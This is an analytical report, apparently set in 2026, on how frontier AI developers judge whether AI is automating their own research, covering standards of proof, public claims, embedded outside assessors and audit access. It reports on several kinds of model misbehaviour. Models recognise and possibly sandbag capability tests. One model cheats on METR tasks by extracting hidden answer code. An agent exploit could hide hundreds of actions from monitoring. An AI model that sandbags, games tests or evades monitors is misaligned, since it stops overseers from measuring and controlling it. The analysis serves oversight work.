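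The choice of baseline may matter even more. Zinner says Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's best guess that about 80% of today's speed-up comes from AI. AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9, and everything else for 0.18. Without AI, progress would have run at 1.18 times its old pace, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. This rough calculation favours Anthropic, but it depends on a guess that METR considers very uncertain.

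Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the threshold, since METR had tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research. He has no direct evidence of intent, and developers change models before release for many reasons. But a company that assesses its models one at a time could release a weakened version while its researchers keep using the stronger one internally. A finding about the company's overall pace, like the one in the prospectus, is harder to avoid this way.

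### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy gives a say over big capability advances to two senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint directors. Mowshowitz calls these veto points in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but stresses that the company can change the policy at any time, so everything ultimately depends on trust. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic may update the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

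Reviewers can examine Anthropic's findings but cannot reverse them. The Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research. Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. METR judged in November that the July models might have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's August finding stood.

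The prospectus gave Anthropic a different reason to be candid, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a material risk. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the offering could be the largest ever. A company selling shares may also want investors to know that its research is speeding up. Both motives favour disclosure, so the positive finding went against Anthropic's interests less than it appears to. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had promised a fuller report on where the company stands against its policy.

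### Google DeepMind's margin

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model Google announced on 30 September 2026, had reached neither of DeepMind's research levels. DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below those levels to give early warning.

The gap between the alert and the critical level is a safety margin, and how wide it needs to be depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, and models gain at most 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70 is then enough, because a model that scores 69 today cannot reach 80 before Google's next assessment. If models start gaining 20 points between assessments, a model could go from 69 to 89 and pass the critical level before the alert is triggered. Google would have to lower the alert to 60 or assess its models twice as often.

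Automating research would speed up AI progress, so a fixed margin is most likely to fail just when Google needs it. A model below the alert threshold has a margin, while one between the alert threshold and the critical level has little or none, but Google could truthfully say that neither has reached the critical level.

### Standards of proof

Companies have sometimes guarded against a danger without first deciding whether it was real. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter defences against the theft of model weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule this out.

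OpenAI did something similar with the cyber skills of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it found that Astra had reached Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, the precautions would have begun 25 days later, and its staff would have kept using a Critical model in the meantime. It began releasing Astra two days after the finding, with its full cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers.

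Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used a rule-out standard, under which a threshold counts as crossed unless the evidence excludes it. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, which civil courts use for most disputes, a threshold counts as crossed if the probability that it has been crossed is above one half. Under an affirmative-proof standard, a model counts as below the threshold until the evidence leaves little doubt that it has crossed.

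The standards differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. A rule-out standard then presumes that the threshold has been crossed unless the developer shows otherwise, while an affirmative-proof standard presumes that it hasn't been crossed unless whoever claims a crossing can prove it. European regulators use the first kind of presumption for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.2 was closer to a more-likely-than-not standard. Under the standard the company used for Opus 4, 32 refits out of 100 would have been more than enough for a positive finding.

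### What each mistake costs

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, such as delayed research, lost sales and computing power spent on monitoring. Let M be the harm from a missed crossing, in which AI systems do much of a company's research without the security and oversight the company had planned for that point. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

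If the certifier declares a crossing, it makes a mistake only when the model has not crossed, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does not declare, it makes a mistake only when the model has crossed, and the expected cost is p × M. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the certifier should declare a crossing when its probability is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the probability is 20% and a false alarm does harm F. Declaring has an expected harm of 0.8F, and not declaring has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9F, or 1.8F. The certifier should therefore declare a crossing, even though the declaration will probably be wrong.

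The same formula also shows how serious a given standard of proof implies each mistake is, relative to the other. In the table, "ruled out" means a probability of 5% or less and "proved" means at least 95%. The companies have not published figures for either term.

| Standard | Declare a crossing when its probability is | At 20% | At 32% | When the standard minimises expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
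| Rule-out | Above 5% | Declare | Declare | A missed crossing costs 19 times a false alarm |
| Cost rule, with M nine times F | Above 10% | Declare | Declare | A missed crossing costs 9 times a false alarm |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Do not declare | Do not declare | The two mistakes cost the same |
| Affirmative proof | At least 95% | Do not declare | Do not declare | A false alarm costs 19 times a missed crossing |

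The 32% column corresponds to Mythos 5.2, if the share of refits at or above 2 is a fair estimate of the probability of a crossing. Declaring a crossing would then have been right if missing one does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a false alarm (0.68 / 0.32). It is hard to see how Anthropic could put the ratio lower, given what it has written about the dangers of automated research. The baseline calculation above suggests that the true probability may have been lower, but even at 20%, a ratio just over four would justify declaring.

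The developer also bears nearly all the harm from a false alarm, while a missed crossing could harm the whole public. If a company counts all of F but only a third of M, a ratio of M to F of nine falls to three, and the probability at which it would declare a crossing rises from 10% to 25%. At a probability of 20%, it would decide not to declare one, which would be sensible from its own point of view. This is a reason to let someone else set the standard of proof, even where the developer does the measuring.

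F, the harm from a false alarm, also depends on what the declaration triggers. For Anthropic, it triggers mostly logging, security research, alignment assessments and outside review, all of which would be useful even if the finding were wrong. For OpenAI, a Critical finding on self-improvement means halting development. A false alarm would do much more harm there, so the same rule requires a higher probability before OpenAI declares the threshold crossed. OpenAI partly avoided this difficulty with Astra's cyber skills by splitting the decision. While the probability was uncertain, it took precautions that it could later lift, and it made its formal finding when it knew more.

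### When the tests run out

A rule-out standard becomes much less useful once tests saturate. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the developer can't use scores to show that a model is still below the threshold, and will have to treat every release as a crossing. People will then stop paying attention to the findings. Anthropic's task tests were already near their limits when it released Opus 4.5, so a strict rule-out standard would arguably have required a positive finding a year before the company made one. If the required response had been a halt, that would have been a serious mistake, since even METR's researchers mostly doubted that the July 2026 models had crossed the threshold.

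However, a constant alarm does little harm if the precautions it triggers are easy to maintain. Few people would want Anthropic to stop logging its AI development because one model in a series scored slightly worse. The precautions also give the developer a reason to build harder tests, since only a better test can justify lifting them. The objection is therefore strong against using rule-out to trigger a halt in development, but weak against using it to trigger better security.

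### When it pays not to look

Requiring affirmative proof that a threshold has been crossed creates the opposite incentive. A company that runs few tests, surveys few people or leaves its internal models out of the trend will rarely find such proof, so its models will officially stay below the threshold. Anthropic applied the same presumption on a small scale when it counted a missing survey answer as a negative. A company can gather too little evidence without acting in bad faith, because a busy team has little reason to look for results that would create more work for it.

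Developers measure their models' abilities for commercial reasons, so they cannot stay entirely ignorant. They have less commercial reason to work out how much of their progress is due to AI, which is the part of the question with the least evidence. One remedy is to make the presumption depend on how hard a developer tried to find out. A developer that ran an agreed set of tests, included its internal models and showed the results to an outsider could get the benefit of the doubt. Otherwise, it would be presumed to have crossed the threshold. Courts do something similar when they assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt its case.

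### When the model knows

A model that recognises a capability test could choose to do badly on it, which can make a negative finding worthless. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In an entry of 16 November in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

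Suppose, for example, that a model has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold before anyone tests it, and that the test never wrongly flags a model below the threshold. If the test misses one crossing in ten, a negative result lowers the probability to about 2%, which is under the 10% line. If models hide their ability so well that the test misses eight crossings in ten, a negative result lowers it only to about 17%, and the certifier should still declare a crossing. To bring the probability below 10%, the test has to catch at least 56% of real crossings. A certifier that cannot show that its test does so cannot rely on a negative result, however many tests it runs.

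There is no sign that current Claude models hide their research skills on that scale. Their index scores have been rising faster than before, which one would not expect if they were deliberately failing. But Anthropic estimates the pace of progress from test scores, so if later models held back, the trend would flatten and the company could mistake this for a slowdown. Anthropic also reviews transcripts of internal use, monitors its models during training and studies their inner workings. Records of real research are particularly useful because a model has less reason to think that ordinary work is a test. A model that also held back at work would be harder to catch, but it would speed up the company's research less.

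## Executives' claims about AI-written code against formal findings

Companies also use records of everyday research for the figures they quote in public, such as the share of their code that AI writes. At about the time they quoted these figures, the same companies were placing their models below their research automation thresholds, though the figures and executives' remarks about them can make it sound as if AI has taken over the research. In the quotations below, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

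| Date in 2026 | Public claim | The company's formal finding |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May | Not crossed (July and August) |
| 3 September | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president: "Welcome to the AGI era" | GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement, as OpenAI's November statement implies |
| 6 September | OpenAI: it has an "automated research intern" | As above |
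| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" | Opus 5.5: not crossed, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 times (22 September) |
| 17 September | Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development | As above |
| October | Google DeepMind: AI writes over 75% of its production code | No significant acceleration of research as a whole; neither research level reached |
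| 14 October | Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder: Google is "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" | As above |

The gap between claims and formal findings is widest at OpenAI. Its High level requires a model to help each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would, and GPT-6 Astra apparently fell short of that on the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. But he described the arrival of AGI as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

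Amodei's and Brin's remarks are harder to fault, because "recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning. Some companies use the term whenever AI helps improve models, and others only when AI improves them autonomously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the article that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the next. In the looser sense, self-improvement began long ago, and a company can announce it regardless of what it formally finds.

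### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains both the 75% figure and the negative finding. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but in September engineers fully delegated only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) to agents, up from 7.5% in April. About 88% of changes still needed human editing. Someone who saw only the 75% figure would imagine far more automation than someone who saw only the 11.9%.

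DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. It surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and tracked Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. After 1 April, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The evidence for the finding is fairly thin, because twelve opinions and a few months of noisy scores cannot exclude a modest acceleration. However, there is no sign in these figures that the pace has doubled.

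Investors heard a more optimistic account. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Brin's remark and reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. Pichai expected more acceleration over the next twelve months because of recursive self-improvement. He may not have contradicted the safety report, since training can get faster without research as a whole getting faster, but an investor who heard him could easily have come away with a different impression from a regulator who read the report.

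### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. The Los Angeles Times explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. For example, a researcher might ask Claude why a training run became unstable and get back a diagnosis and a tested fix. The researcher would still have to choose the question and check the answer.

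Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Rating by hand would have been hard, because about 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform in August, according to therandomarchivist. But Claude is in effect grading Claude's work, so it might overrate work that resembles its own or miss the point at which a person rescued a failing task. Switching to a newer rating model could also change the share even if the work stayed the same. Outsiders could check for these problems by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

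The index also does not measure acceleration. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time, and the tasks Claude led took them no time, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Anthropic estimated in September that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, so some of the gain would have to come from work that Claude only helped with, or from something other than AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI accelerated their research mainly by assisting people, according to an extract in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. A company could therefore cross an acceleration threshold while its models lead only a small part of the research.

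### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI expects its research intern to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's definition sets no minimum success rate, so it is hard to know what evidence would have counted against the claim. From January to July, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

In its November follow-up, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Rates varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour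 research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI calculated the success rates in its September report by having an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. That method does not hold the mix of tasks constant. OpenAI warned in November that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks, with a 79% success rate, and coding tasks for running finished models, with a 25% success rate, the overall rate would be 52%. Switching to four monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise it to 68%, even if the agents got no better at either. The overall rate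 could also understate improvement, because researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Anthropic reported METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours on METR's benchmark. Months later, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of real tasks of two to four hours. Naam attributes this gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as a success or failure. This is a good reason not to use benchmark results to forecast everyday work, but a weaker reason to doubt that research is speeding up, because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before even though people still directed the work.

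A survey in the November report may be more useful to a certifier than any of these success rates. According to Infobae, OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer to work with its latest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, and 27 chose the latest model. The question is close to the definition of High, but it was hypothetical, the sample was small, and the internal model may not have been the one OpenAI released.

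OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.67 (1 / 0.6). Agent use grew by much more than that, with agents' working time per researcher 11 times as high in October as in May.

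### Why a share of code is not an acceleration

Suppose that coding takes 40% of research time, and that AI begins to write 80% of the code while people write the other 20% at their old speed. If the AI's share takes up none of their time, coding takes a fifth as long as before, which makes it five times faster. The other 60% of the work takes as long as it always did, so the speed-up for research as a whole is

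1 / (0.60 + 0.40 / 5) = 1 / 0.68 = 1.47

If coding took up 40% of research time, making it instant would speed up research by a factor of 1 / 0.60, or about 1.67. To double the pace of research, coding would need to have taken up at least half of research time if it became instant, or at least 62.5% if it became five times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that do not get faster limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Human review already became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Because review takes time too, having AI write 80% of the code would make coding less than five times faster. The Decoder's headline about the same Anthropic paper put the share at over 90%, but that would make little difference, since the same calculation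 gives an overall speedup of 1.56 times at 90%.

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding, which is no longer true. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, but that some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If AI made coding five times faster and also doubled the speed of half the remaining work, research overall would be 1.89 times faster. With instant coding and the same help elsewhere, it would be 2.22 times faster. Modest help with the rest of the job can therefore matter more than the last improvements in coding.

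It also assumes that researchers divide their work in fixed proportions. In that case, even if coding took no time, the amount of useful code could rise to only 1.67 times its old level, because the other work would limit progress. Yet Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concludes that researchers' output has more than doubled. Researchers might be replacing other work with coding, for instance by running a quick experiment where they would once have spent an afternoon thinking. But the extra code may also be less valuable. One reply to Kwa describes testing more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

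Waiting for chips to run experiments could also limit the gain. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the record does not show how much AI contributed.

OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for agent use might suggest. Its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The indexes differ, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of about 17% is far smaller than an elevenfold rise.

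### Whether such claims should have consequences

US securities law covers some of these statements. It prohibits companies from misleading investors about facts a reasonable investor would consider important, including through half-truths, which are accurate statements that omit something essential. "AI writes 75% of our code" could be a half-truth if executives used it to imply faster research while knowing that research was no faster. But courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague enthusiasm, and "treadmill" and "AGI era" are probably vague enough. The law also protects only investors, who lose money when a company exaggerates its progress. It does not cover the greater danger to the public, which is that a company understates its progress.

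California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is more directly relevant because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from frontier models. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover most disagreements about an uncertain speed-up.

OpenAI wants governments to require public reporting on self-improvement, which would stop companies from publishing figures only when the results suited them. But if each company could still choose its own definitions, one could report the equivalent of Google's 75% and another the equivalent of Google's 11.9%, and readers might conclude that the first was far ahead. The rule would need common definitions and some outside checks of the underlying records.

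Indicators alone would also leave readers to guess whether a threshold had been crossed. Governments could require companies to publish their current formal finding next to the indicators and explain any apparent conflict. Journalists and investors could then check an executive's remarks against the company's written position. Google's Argon report already comes close to meeting such a requirement.

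Harsh penalties for mistakes could make companies publish less. OpenAI chose to release its success rates, including the unflattering 25%. If every uncertain estimate could lead to a lawsuit, its lawyers might advise against doing so again. A reporting requirement would work better if it punished companies for hiding or falsifying evidence, but not for honest estimates that turned out to be wrong.

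## Outside assessors working inside the companies

A rule against hiding evidence works only if someone can search for what a company has hidden. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, who could do some of this searching. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, the day before it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. None of the agreements, as OpenAI described them, includes checking that rating.

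### From Amodei's pledge to signed agreements

In September, Dario Amodei proposed in an essay that AI laboratories bring in outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

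Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic removes something, METR can publicly dispute the removal but cannot reveal what was removed.

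Only METR has such good terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, for instance, is in this tier to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

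In the month Anthropic announced this arrangement, METR also estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace. An outsider has therefore already measured what Anthropic's acceleration test covers. Nobody has announced a similar assessment for OpenAI's thresholds.

### What OpenAI's four assessors examine

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months; two public reports |
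| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI uses after training | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |

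OpenAI says these first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards", but some of the results could still help a body certifying the self-improvement threshold. Apollo, for example, will examine claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If any of these claims were false, low scores on research tasks would be less trustworthy, because a model might be deliberately underperforming. Apollo has not agreed to judge whether Astra helps a researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would.

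Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest to the rating process. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release models, but this would not let Transluce decide whether a model is High or Critical. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls all four organisations good choices but objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Those commitments include rating models honestly under OpenAI's framework.

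### Access, interviews and publication

OpenAI had tried on-site assessment from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine its monitoring system. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. They still found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions.

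In the separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first allowed three researchers two days on site and eventually extended this to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Assessors with only six days to review so many logs may not be able to make much use of their access.

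The November agreements allow more time but restrict whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo can interview employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to add people to the approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an outsider has missed.

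These limits would be a particular problem for a self-improvement rating. The High level depends on how much a model helps the whole research staff, so an assessor would want to hear from a representative sample. If OpenAI picked only researchers who found the model disappointing, the assessor could do everything else properly and still rate the model too low.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that agents now design most of her team's experiments, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

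In a dispute over evidence, Apollo's main remedy is to say publicly that something is missing. A certifier would need a stronger remedy, such as presuming the threshold had been crossed whenever a developer withheld evidence it could safely have shown to a small group of assessors. OpenAI would then have a reason to confirm the researcher's remark or produce records showing she was mistaken.

Transluce faces a different restriction. It cannot tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones that might speed up OpenAI's research before anyone outside has heard of them.

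### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has already judged one OpenAI model against the Critical level, with much less access. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to measure its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR could not get a reliable figure because the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

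| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the assessor excludes those four attempts. The tasks would then be longer than the model's 50% time horizon, shorter than it, or exactly at it. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the four honestly if it had tried. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several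 of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. If the best existing models could not fully automate research, a model at about the same level presumably could not either.

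This is a sensible argument for a model a long way below a threshold. It becomes weaker as models approach the threshold, because a model about as good as one that only just fell short could still cross it. Research automation is also dangerous largely because it could make progress depart from its old trend, so an assessor who assumes that the trend will hold is assuming part of what the assessment is supposed to determine. And the benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was judging.

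The conclusion was probably still right. OpenAI's later figures on how often people had to help its agents are hard to reconcile with full automation, whatever the correct time horizon was. Records of ordinary work were better evidence on this question than METR's specialised test, and only OpenAI held such records.

METR's judgement also concerned only the Critical level. OpenAI decided on its own that GPT-5.6 Sol was below High, which was a closer call and determined the model's rating.

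### What a certifier would need to see

For the June evaluation, METR had access to the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This is much more access than the public gets, but not enough to certify most of the thresholds.

| Access | What an assessor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Its scores on the assessor's own research tasks | How unreleased models perform |
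| A version without safeguards, with its chain of thought | Whether refusals hide ability, and whether the model cheats or suspects a test | How much it helps with real research |
| The company's figures and answers | Whether the company's evidence supports its finding | Whether that evidence is complete and accurate |
| Internal models and training checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) | The trend with unreleased models included, and whether the company weakened a model before release | What caused the trend to change |
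| Usage logs, computing records and free choice of interviews | How much research agents do, where people step in, and how far staff and computing power have grown | How fast research would have gone without AI |
| The training code, with computing power for experiments | How much of the gain comes from better methods and how much from more computing power | How much of the improvement in methods is due to AI |

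The last two rows matter most for the tests based on the pace of progress. An assessor could train one small model with old methods and another with new ones, using equal computing power, to see how much the methods had improved. To estimate AI's contribution, it could assign similar research problems to staff with and without agents. Neither experiment would be conclusive, but both would be better than asking employees to guess how productive they would have been without agents. METR proposed in October that outsiders running experiments should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

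Deeper access also matters for assessing alignment. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour. A later model that seemed to misbehave less might be safer, or might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot distinguish between the two.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on an assessor's conclusion. At lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly describe a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company.

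They call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

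By this description, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like level 1, and its access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2. OpenAI's November agreements are harder to place because they give deep access to narrow subjects. Level 1 might be enough to show that a model cannot do a researcher's job, but it could hardly show whether a company has doubled its pace of research, which depends on all its models, staff and computing power. A body that certifies acceleration therefore needs at least level 2.

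Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. METR's June judgement, for example, might have lapsed when OpenAI had its next model. Expiry would be important even for embedded teams. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, but the company's last two Astra releases came about ten weeks apart, so the models may change before Apollo finishes writing about them.

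### The case for compulsory access

Both companies give assessors access voluntarily and could withdraw it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) argues that governments should consider making such access compulsory. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Developers use their newest systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research before any outsider noticed. Existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or do not say which indicators companies must report. The figures companies volunteer are incomplete and uneven.

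The paper suggests that governments could require companies to report standard indicators to the state and to outside auditors. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists these as the share of research that AI has automated, the rate of progress, the division of research spending, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. The paper also suggests that governments could require independent bodies to evaluate AI systems before internal use, or to work inside certain companies, where they would audit or even supervise research.

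A certifier could use all of these indicators. The share of research that is automated is relevant to tests of whether models can replace staff, and the rate of progress is relevant to tests of acceleration. Spending figures would help show whether money and computing power explain a faster pace. The last indicator could reveal that people had stopped making the important decisions, even if progress had not yet sped up. An embedded auditor can check how a company produced its numbers, and standard indicators let governments compare auditors at different companies.

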